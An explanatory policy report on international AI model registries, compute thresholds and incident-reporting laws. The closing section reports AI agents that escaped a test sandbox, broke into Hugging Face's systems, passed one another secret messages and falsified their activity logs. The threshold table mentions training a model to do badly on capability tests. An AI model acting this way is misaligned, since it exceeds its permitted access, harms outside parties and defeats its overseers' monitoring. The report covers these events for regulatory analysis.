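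Part of o1's improvement came from extra training after the main run. EU rules count that compute toward a model's training total, but an operation at this stage may add more ability than an earlier one, so the total can understate what the model can do. The rest of the improvement came from computation at the time of use, which the total leaves out. The same model does better when it uses more computation to answer, so the same training total can correspond to several levels of ability. Caputo (2025) points out that officials could once roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the resources used in its main training run, and that this seems to be changing.

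Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, creates another gap because the European Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model. If a developer spent 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a large model and 5 × 10^24 on a small one that learned from it, the small one would fall below the threshold, even if it could do most of the same work. Merging, which combines the weights of two models, has the opposite problem. The developer has to add the models' training compute together, so two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce one above the threshold, even though merging takes hardly any computing and may add little ability.

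As training methods improve, increasingly capable systems can also fall below a fixed compute threshold. Ball estimated that training efficiency improves by around 400% a year. Even if that means only that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a quarter each year, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B a year later with about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold.

Countries may also count training compute differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether the total should include generating synthetic training data and running experiments that fail. Eleven days after they published, the European Commission decided to count synthetic data generation, unless the data is public, and to leave out most failed experiments. Another government could decide otherwise, and the same model could then be above the threshold in one country and below it in another, even if both set the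 threshold at the same number. An international registry would therefore need a shared method of counting as well as a shared threshold.

### Other ways to draw the line

The EU's legal test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The European Commission can accept a company's evidence that its model does not. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

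A registry could select models by capability alone, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to order a capability-based definition. But a developer cannot test a model before training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a rule triggered by dangerous abilities would reward companies for not looking for them. McKernon and colleagues considered the capability tests available in 2024 inadequate and proposed using several criteria. A model would have to be registered if it was trained with 10^26 FLOP or on 10^14 tokens of data, or if it had 10^12 parameters active at a time. A much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP would apply to models that were trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as biological weapons, or were shown to make such work easier.

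The table sets out the weaknesses of each approach.

| Test | What it would miss | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Small reasoning models, distilled models | Stop just below the line, or distil a larger model |
| Capability | Abilities that nobody tested for | Test less, or train the model to do badly on the test |
| Research spending | Capable developers with low costs | Book AI spending under another heading |
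| Revenue | State laboratories, start-ups without sales | Put the AI work in a separate company |
| Number of users | Internal models, private copies of open-weight models | Sell through other firms and count only direct customers |
| A regulator's list | Models the regulator has not heard of | Keep quiet about new models, or lobby to stay off the list |

Company accounts are probably the hardest of these to manipulate, at least where auditors check them. A revenue test can count a whole corporate group, so that a company can't avoid registration by splitting up. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. A registry could also require a filing when either the company or the model meets a threshold. A company would then have to evade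 two unrelated tests, and a cheap but powerful model would still have to be registered because of its compute.

### How many models would qualify

Epoch AI identified 33 public models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. Two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26 FLOP. Only nine of the estimates count as high-precision. For many of the others, Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The 33 models came from 12 developers, which is another reason to organise a registry by company.

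Two forecasts cover the period since then. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started by projecting the total computing power used for AI, assuming it grows about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives their median for each year and the range that contained 90% of the results.

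| | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for AI investment give 10 and 80 models for 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030. The forecasts rest on an estimate of how much compute the largest training run will use each year, based on investment, chip prices and the length of runs, and on an estimate of how many other models will use nearly as much.

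The forecasts agree quite well for the end of 2026, but both draw on Epoch AI's list of notable models, so they share its gaps. Neither includes models that companies keep secret. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within the predicted ranges, but this is a weak test because they built the method with data from the same years. They also warn that their totals may exceed the number of models under EU law, since some models are available only in countries such as China. A world registry would include those models, so the forecasts suit it better than the EU.

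McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers update each entry twice a year. A registry using the EU's threshold would then receive about 150 updates a year for the models existing at the end of 2026 and 330 for those existing at the end of 2028. It would also receive about 48 new registrations during 2028. A small office could process the forms, but examining the tests behind them would take far more people.

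A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of new models it covers nearly constant, as the last column shows. But officials would have to know the size of the largest training run, and a developer that exaggerated its own run would raise the threshold for everyone else. A moving threshold would also drop models that are no longer near the frontier but are as dangerous as before. Governments can instead set a fixed threshold and raise it when needed. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

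### Successive versions

GPT-3 began as a family of eight models, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty, according to McKernon and colleagues. They propose letting a developer register a family under its most capable members. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the previous best by, say, 20% in size, compute, training data or a relevant capability. Smaller updates would need only a name. Any version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family, because by then better methods could make a model of the same size much more capable.

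The European Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main training run. A registry that followed this rule would have fewer entries, but a reasoning model and the chatbot it was developed from could share one entry despite very different abilities. According to ZwillGen, California requires a developer to publish a report for each new or "substantially modified" version. The same update could therefore require revised documents in the EU and a new public report in California. An international registry could accommodate both rules by giving each model family one identifier and adding a version number to it.

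### Modified models and open-weight copies

When a company modifies another company's model, the European Commission considers it the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. As a guide, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could retrain the model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the threshold, even though training a new model with that much compute would require notification. If the company does not know how much compute the original model used and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

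A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes. If the original model carried systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications cross the limit today.

The rule also measures how much effort went into a model better than how dangerous the model is. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards often takes very little compute, according to Ball, so an altered copy could stay far below the limit and not require separate registration.

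A registry cannot list every copy of a model, so it would have to rely on companies to cite the original model's identifier when they build products on it. Under EU rules, the developer that uploads the weights is responsible, not the website that hosts them. The European Commission says open-weight developers are exempt from some paperwork unless their model carries systemic risk.

Another EU rule could help an international registry if a developer's home country refuses to join. When a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and another company brings the model in as part of a product, the European Commission treats that company as the provider. Registry members could likewise require the first importer of a foreign model to register it, although the importer might know little about its training.

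### Models used only inside a company

McKernon and colleagues gave two reasons for not requiring entries during development, the stage at which Larch failed its test. The first is that early entries would be unreliable, because the developer would not yet know the final compute or test results. The second is that many experimental models never reach the public.

EU rules can apply before a model is released. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate its compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the total will exceed the threshold. If Larch was large enough and its developer planned to sell it in the EU, the Commission would have known of it by about mid-January. But the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Internal use counts only if it is essential to a product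 or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used a model only to trade with its own money might never have to notify anyone.

California's law applies to a developer from the start of training, whether or not it plans to release the model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own use and storage of a model as well as its deployment. However, the developer has to publish its report only when it releases the model.

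Companies do not always choose when their models are released. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, states that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. Each delay lengthens the period in which a finished model exists but is missing from a registry based on release.

Filing in two stages would answer most of McKernon and colleagues' objections. At the start of a large training run, a developer would give only its name, the expected compute and the planned dates. It would complete the entry before releasing the model or using it regularly in-house, whichever came first. A cancelled project would need only a closing date. Military models would probably stay outside any such rule, and inspectors would still need a way to detect undeclared runs.

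## What existing model registers collect

Several governments already require developers to report on their models. In the EU, most of this information goes to the European Commission or stays in the developer's files. In China it goes to the internet regulator, and in California developers publish it on their own websites. None of these governments has announced plans for a registry as comprehensive as the one McKernon and colleagues designed in 2024, so that design is a useful standard for judging the existing requirements.

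### The fullest design

The registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023 would record each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would describe these in confidence to a secure government office, which in the United States could be part of the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The models and data files would stay with the developers.

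McKernon and colleagues expanded the four fields to about a dozen headings and set out how accurate the figures should be. An entry begins with the developer's legal and trade names, registered address and emergency contact. Each version of a model has its own name, release date and status, which shows whether the developer has withdrawn it. A second list contains details that a registry could ask for but might find harder to obtain, including the developer's owners, large customers and government contracts.

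The developer would report the total number of parameters to within 10%, and how many are active at a time, because some models use only a small share of them for each token. It would report training compute, including any retraining, to within 10% of an independent assessment, and the number of training tokens to within 5%. It would choose the types of data from a list that includes text, images, video and genetic data. The proposal's summary also mentions the data's provenance, but the detailed recommendation leaves source and copyright for later. Developers treat their data as a trade secret and fear lawsuits over it, so a dispute about provenance could delay the registry.

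In other fields, the developer would describe the model's design in enough detail for an expert to distinguish it from similar models, but not enough to copy it. The developer would also state how much computing capacity it has and which cloud company it uses, but not where the data centres are. It would describe how it protects the weights, what the model is for, what it monitors after release and which warning signs would make it act.

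McKernon and colleagues would have developers report the results of whatever safety tests they had run, including successful attempts to get around safeguards. Larch's April failure happened during a test, so it would probably appear in Larch's June entry. McKernon and colleagues would not require any particular test, because they considered the tests of 2024 too immature. A developer that tests very little would therefore have little to report, and its entry might show fewer problems than a careful competitor's.

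Developers file before releasing a model and then update the filing twice a year, a compromise between quarterly and yearly reporting. In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce drafted a rule that would require quarterly reports, each with a forecast of the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers and add little that matters for safety, while a yearly update would be out of date before the next one.

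### How the two proposals would enforce registration

Both proposals rely on customers to help enforce registration. McKernon and colleagues would set up a public search page and give each registered model an identifier and a digital certificate, similar to the padlock a browser shows for a secure website. A business that used an unregistered model would be fined, perhaps after a grace period of six to twelve months. They favor this approach because it needs fewer inspectors. Developers that failed to register would also pay fines, based on their turnover. For comparison, they cite the $2.3 billion that the drug company Pfizer paid in 2009, about 4.6% of its turnover.

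Hadfield and colleagues propose removing a model from the registry if its developer files deceptive information. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so every customer would have to stop using the removed model at once. A regulator might hesitate to remove a model that hospitals and banks depend on.

Another gap is that customers need to verify only models above the registry's thresholds, but can't measure how much compute a developer used. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is registered or doesn't need to be. A customer could sue over a false guarantee, but would first have to discover that it was false.

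McKernon and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. A registry holds secrets that rivals and hostile states would want, and heavy paperwork could slow developers down or discourage them from complying. Developers might describe their designs vaguely, knowing that officials would struggle to check them. They might also put every new model into one existing family to avoid full entries, so McKernon and colleagues would hold the whole family to the strictest rule that any member triggers. The public might also assume that a model is safe because its developer has tested it, even if the tests could not have found the danger.

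### The European Union's notifications and list

The EU comes closest to this design for large models. A provider's two-week notice to the Commission must include the information needed to show that its model has reached the compute threshold for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, a provider that wants an exception must argue for it in the same notice, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission rejects the argument. If the Commission has designated a model on other grounds, the provider can ask for a review after six months, but only with new reasons.

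The same article obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list and does not specify what an entry should contain. Epoch AI counted 33 models above the threshold worldwide by mid-2025, which gives a rough idea of how long a full list would be. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU. A list that recorded versions and where they were on sale would have included this information.

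Most of the detail about models is in documents outside the registers. The European Commission requires providers to keep technical documentation on a model's design, training, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and to give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter document about its intended tasks and technical requirements. Providers that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to send the AI Office a report on the risks and evaluations of each model with systemic risk. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content.

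Compliance with that last duty has been patchy. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones had hesitated to share information, including these summaries (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin looked for the summaries, found 39, and thought that another 20 models should have had one (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). If that is right, about a third of the required summaries were missing, even after the lab excluded models with a later deadline.

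The summaries that do exist are hard to compare. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the official template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures for the size and make-up of a dataset. If two providers both tick a box for one to ten trillion tokens, a reader cannot tell whether one used nine times as much data as the other.

### What the EU has done with the information

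The AI Office mostly talked to companies in the first year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office has received information from providers since August 2025 and prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information, test models itself, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

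It used the first of these powers quickly. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that it sent formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents such providers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then. The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about that year's incidents, asking how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

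Under the EU's system, the Commission knew whom to ask these questions and had the legal power to ask them, as advocates of registration had hoped. But it still had to ask how many incidents there had been. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

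The AI Office has a few other sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider. In the Larch example, the logistics firm could use that channel if the developer had given it poor documentation.

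### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU also plans a separate database for AI systems in fields such as education, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. It lists systems by use, so it could include a small program that ranks students, but would include a frontier model only if someone built it into a product for one of these fields. McKernon and colleagues describe it mainly as a directory of contacts, because the AI Act covers testing, logs and security elsewhere.

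In July 2026 an amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that already have their own safety rules. Until the rules apply, the database can't be a complete list of high-risk systems. It might never include the logistics firm's software, since ordering medicines doesn't clearly fall under any of the listed fields.

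### China's filings

China has two overlapping systems. McKernon and colleagues trace the first to rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, which the government extended in 2022 and 2023. Providers have to file if their algorithm generates content, or if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They submit their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch.

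The second system covers generative AI services that are open to the public. The provider must file a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the service cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing, so the system works more like licensing than registration. A company that connects its product to a model that has already completed this process files a lighter registration with the regulator's provincial office.

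The regulator publishes the name of each accepted service, the company behind it, its province and the date. It had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total had roughly doubled by November 2025. Another 105 products had completed the lighter registration by the end of 2024. These totals are far larger than any count of frontier models because the rules have no compute threshold. They apply to services the public can use, including a bank's customer-service chatbot, and exempt even a powerful model if a laboratory uses it only in-house.

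McKernon and colleagues conclude that China designed its registry mainly to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion. A foreign safety institute would therefore probably learn little from the filings about, for example, whether a model can write malware. But an international registry should copy China's rule that companies must display the name and filing number of the accepted model their product uses. If that rule had applied to the logistics firm in the Larch example, anyone reading its report in November could have seen which model the software used.

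### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 briefly required developers in the United States to notify the federal government of models above a compute threshold. McKernon and colleagues list what developers had to report if a model could also serve military or other dangerous purposes: current and planned training, the physical and digital security around it, who owned the weights and how they protected them, and the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. The government would have learned of large training runs before they finished, which it would not under either of the two registry proposals.

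No existing model was above the threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024, and the Department of Commerce had only drafted its detailed rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. Presidents can issue executive orders quickly, and revoke their predecessors' orders just as quickly, because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

California now has the most detailed American rules. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report with each frontier model it releases, giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and explain how far outside evaluators took part. These larger developers must publish a general safety framework too and, normally every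 three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 does not require developers to publish a model's size or training compute, even though training compute determines whether the law applies. Another law, AB 2013, requires a public summary of training data. California has no central list of the reports developers publish under SB 53, so anyone counting the state's frontier models has to check each company's website and could miss companies they don't know about.

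New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. If that office keeps a list of the developers it supervises, the list could become the nearest American equivalent to a register.

### The Hiroshima reports

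The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which the OECD runs, is the only one of these arrangements designed to be international. Organisations answer a seven-part questionnaire on topics including risk evaluation, information security, incident management and safety research. The OECD publishes the answers, and 25 organisations had responded by February 2026.

The answers are in free text, so they are difficult to compare. One company could answer a question by explaining that it hires outside experts to attack each model for several weeks, while another could answer it by writing only that it carries out "rigorous adversarial testing". The OECD does not audit the reports. The reports are useful for learning how companies organise safety work, but they would contribute very little to a registry or census.

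### A sample entry for Larch

Suppose Larch has 600 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. The formula from the previous section puts its training compute at about 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU and California thresholds. Suppose also that the developer earns more than $500 million a year, offers Larch to the public in the EU, China and California, has signed the EU's code of practice and has filed a Hiroshima report. The table shows who would receive each piece of information. "On request" means that the developer must have it ready for the regulator.

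| Field | 2024 proposal | EU | China | California | Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | Government | Government | Public | Public | Public |
| Model's name | Government; the public can check it | Government; public list required | Public | Public | Not required |
| Release: June | Government | On request | Date of filing only | Public | No |
| Size: 600 billion parameters | Government | On request | Not public | No | No |
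| Training compute: 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP | Government | Government | Not public | No | No |
| Training data: 40 trillion tokens | Government | Public, as a range | Not public | Public summary | General practice only |
| Results of safety tests | Government | Government | Self-assessment, to government | Public summary | General practice only |
| Use inside the company, April to June | No | No | No | Summary of risks, to government | No |
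| Logistics firm's product uses Larch | No | No | Product must display the model | No | No |
| Number of people working on Larch's safety | No | No | No | No | No figure required |
| Identifier valid in every country | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the developer's name is available under all five. The EU would collect most of the technical facts, but outsiders would see few of them. California would make more public, though mostly in the developer's own words. The last two rows are empty even under the 2024 proposal. The number of safety staff is missing because all five cover models or practices, not people, so a census of safety work would need a new source of data.

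### Whether the registers could be joined

The simplest way to make an international record would be to combine the records governments already have, but the first obstacle is that their entries describe different things. Each EU notification covers a model, each Chinese filing a service, and each Hiroshima report an organisation. One model can support several Chinese services, each with its own filing, so the sum of the Chinese and EU totals would have no clear meaning.

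Even where two registers have the same field, their values for the same model may differ. The EU accepts an error of up to 30% in training compute, while McKernon and colleagues' 2024 proposal would allow 10%. Larch's developer could report 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP to the EU and 1.58 × 10^26 to a registry that followed the proposal, and both figures would be within the rules. An official comparing them might reasonably think they described two different models.

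Test results are even harder to combine. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that providers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these decisions as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Readers could then at least see when two models with "no serious risk found" had been tested very differently, but comparing the results would require developers to run the same tests.

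The missing identifier is the easiest problem to fix. Without one, someone combining the records would have to match models by name, and one name can cover dozens of models. Each government could keep its own numbering system and ask developers to list any filing numbers the same model has elsewhere. An international body could maintain a table matching those numbers.

Volunteers could already build a public index of developers, model names and release dates from China's lists, the reports that companies in California post on their websites, and whatever the European Commission publishes. The index would be incomplete and contain almost nothing about what the models can do. To add that information, governments would have to share the confidential parts of their files with one another, but the EU and China collect those files under laws written for their own regulators.

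## Counting AI incidents

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,500 events in early December 2026. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, had reached number 1,697 in September. Both cover the whole world, so most of the gap must come from what each one counts and how it finds events. Governments that wanted a joint count would have to agree on what to count and how to find it, and their laws currently differ widely on both.

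### What counts as an incident

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident most broadly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's severity scale has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community and may exceed its ability to cope. Near misses have no level of their own and count as hazards, together with dangers that never came close to hurting anyone.

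The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which must involve a death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted the definition of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. The definition covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury; and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

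The fourth kind requires no harm, but it must meet three conditions. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, it must do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and the event must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the only kind of near miss that the three states' laws cover.

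Definitions also differ on attacks by outsiders. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers harm caused by AI systems but excludes cases where an outsider compromises a system, though it acknowledges that the two can be related. California counts the theft of a model as an incident if someone is hurt as a result. A count that mixed the two approaches would treat the same kind of theft as an AI incident in one place and an ordinary computer crime in another.

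### Larch under each definition

The table shows how each definition would probably apply to the two events in the Larch example: the April test, which staff stopped before it did harm, and the hospital's cancelled medicine deliveries in November.

| Definition | April: the failed test | November: cancelled deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard | Incident; serious incident if a patient was badly harmed |
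| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident | Serious incident only if a patient died or was badly harmed, since the disruption was reversible |
| California and New York | Only if Larch deceived its developer and the event showed a much greater catastrophic risk | Only if a patient was injured and the cause was a loss of control over the model |
| AI Incident Database | A "near harm", if the developer publishes it | Incident, once somebody submits a public report |

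The November answers depend on what happened to the patients, which the hospital knows but Larch's developer may never hear about. The EU and California place their duties for frontier models on the developer, so a developer could miss a reportable incident without hiding anything.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is built from documents that people submit, mostly news articles. Editors review each submission and decide whether it belongs to an existing incident or should be numbered as a new one. They then add details using standard lists of harms and technical causes. The highest report number in September 2026 was 7,977. If the numbering has no large gaps, that is an average of nearly five reports per incident.

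Recent entries show how broad the database is. In one, an AI note-taking tool added a false statement about drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. In others, police officers used licence-plate readers to track their partners. These events would all fall well below California's threshold.

The number of new entries depends heavily on the editors' work. In a roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026), an editor who had been searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for missed incidents reports adding 109 incidents between February and April 2026, many of them older events. An event's link to AI can also become known long after it happens. In September 2026 the database added a knife attack in Zürich from October 2024, because the indictment stated that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it. The total for 2024 can therefore keep rising for years.

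### The OECD's monitor

The OECD collects its entries automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that mention AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The larger model then classifies each article, and if most fall into a different category, the monitor moves the event there.

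Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write a summary and record the country, the type of harm and the people affected. To avoid counting an event twice, the system finds the ten summaries already in the monitor that are most similar to the new one and asks a language model whether any describe the same event. The system collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to produce a second entry. The OECD does not check whether the news reports are true.

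The monitor labelled 11 of the first 17 entries listed for 1 December 2026 as incidents and six as hazards, though none of the six was a near miss. Four of the hazards were warnings or forecasts about the financial system, including a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that asset prices would fall worldwide. The other two were a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit and an army's warning about fake content on social media.

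The machine also made errors in sorting incidents into entries. It combined a hacking test on a simulated network in Britain with a real attack on the Canadian government, and a separate entry seems to describe the same Canadian attack.

Hazards explain only part of the difference between the two totals. If that day's proportions were typical, about 12,600 of the OECD's entries would be incidents, still more than seven times the AI Incident Database's total. The remaining difference probably comes from automatic collection, duplicates and broader inclusion criteria, which cover, for example, the loss of farmland to data centres. Both databases miss events that nobody has made public. The OECD's total is better for tracking press coverage of AI, while the smaller database is better for studying individual failures because a person has read the reports.

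### A common form

The OECD has also designed an incident reporting form that governments could share. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 fields from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and an international list of product recalls. It keeps ten that appear in at least three of the schemes and adds 19 that give other essential information. Anyone could file a report, including users, victims and government bodies.

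Only seven of the 29 fields are compulsory:

| Compulsory field | What the reporter enters |
|---|---|
| Title | A short name for the event |
| Description | What happened |
| Link to AI | Whether the system was a direct cause, contributed, failed to act, or was misused, among other options |
| Submitter | Name of the reporter's organisation, role and relation to the event |
| Supporting material | Documents or links |
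| Severity | A step on the scale from hazard to disaster |
| Type of harm | Physical, psychological, economic, environmental and so on |

The form's fields for the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system or product, and the organisation behind it are all optional. This makes sense for a patient who knows only that something went wrong, but it is a serious weakness in a form for companies, because a valid report could leave out everything needed to match it with another report of the same event. The form also has an optional field for whether the underlying model contributed, but it has no field for the model's registration number, so a report on the November event could be complete without mentioning Larch.

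Perset and colleagues say that authorities may make more fields compulsory to suit their needs. Countries that join Singapore's proposed reporting pilot could easily do this by requiring companies to fill in the date, country and model.

### Legal duties to report

The table sets out the main duties that apply to developers of advanced or generative models.

| Place | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Penalty |
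|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a public safety authority in urgent cases | Up to $1 million per violation |
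| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State government | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| China | Illegal content; misuse of generative services | "Promptly" or "timely" | The internet regulator and other authorities | Set by wider internet and data laws |

The EU's code of practice bases its deadlines for reporting incidents on their severity. A company that has signed the code has two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It can complete the report later. From December 2027, providers of high-risk AI systems will have a separate duty to report to national authorities.

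California's incident reports contain little. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer has to give the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025), but the office will publish its first report about the incidents in 2027. The state may share individual reports with the federal government, but the law doesn't provide for sharing them with a foreign government or an international body.

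The Chinese duties mainly concern what a service produces. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a company that finds illegal content or misuse of its generative service has to stop it, fix the problem and inform the authorities. Separate rules require companies that offer deepfake tools to remove illegal or harmful content, record it and report it. The list leaves out China's general rules on data and cybersecurity, which may cover a break-in by an AI agent. Reports under the generative AI rules would mostly concern forbidden text and images, so adding their total to California's would make no sense.

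### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

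OpenAI also notified the EU authorities, though it is unclear whether it had to. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased research model. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI may therefore have reported the breach voluntarily, or under a duty that covered only GPT-5.6 Sol.

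An official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. No one had died or been injured, so only the deception category could apply.

Arnold and Llerena read the law more carefully than KQED, which reported that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. In their reading, the exclusion covers tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability and did not intend its models to attack a real company. They still doubted that the breach met the law's other conditions, particularly that it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and noted that outsiders could not tell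 whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Some of that evidence emerged after the official spoke. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to argue, but they do not settle the question of catastrophic risk. Under California's definition, a company decides whether to report based on facts that may emerge only from an investigation, yet the report is supposed to help the state decide whether to investigate.

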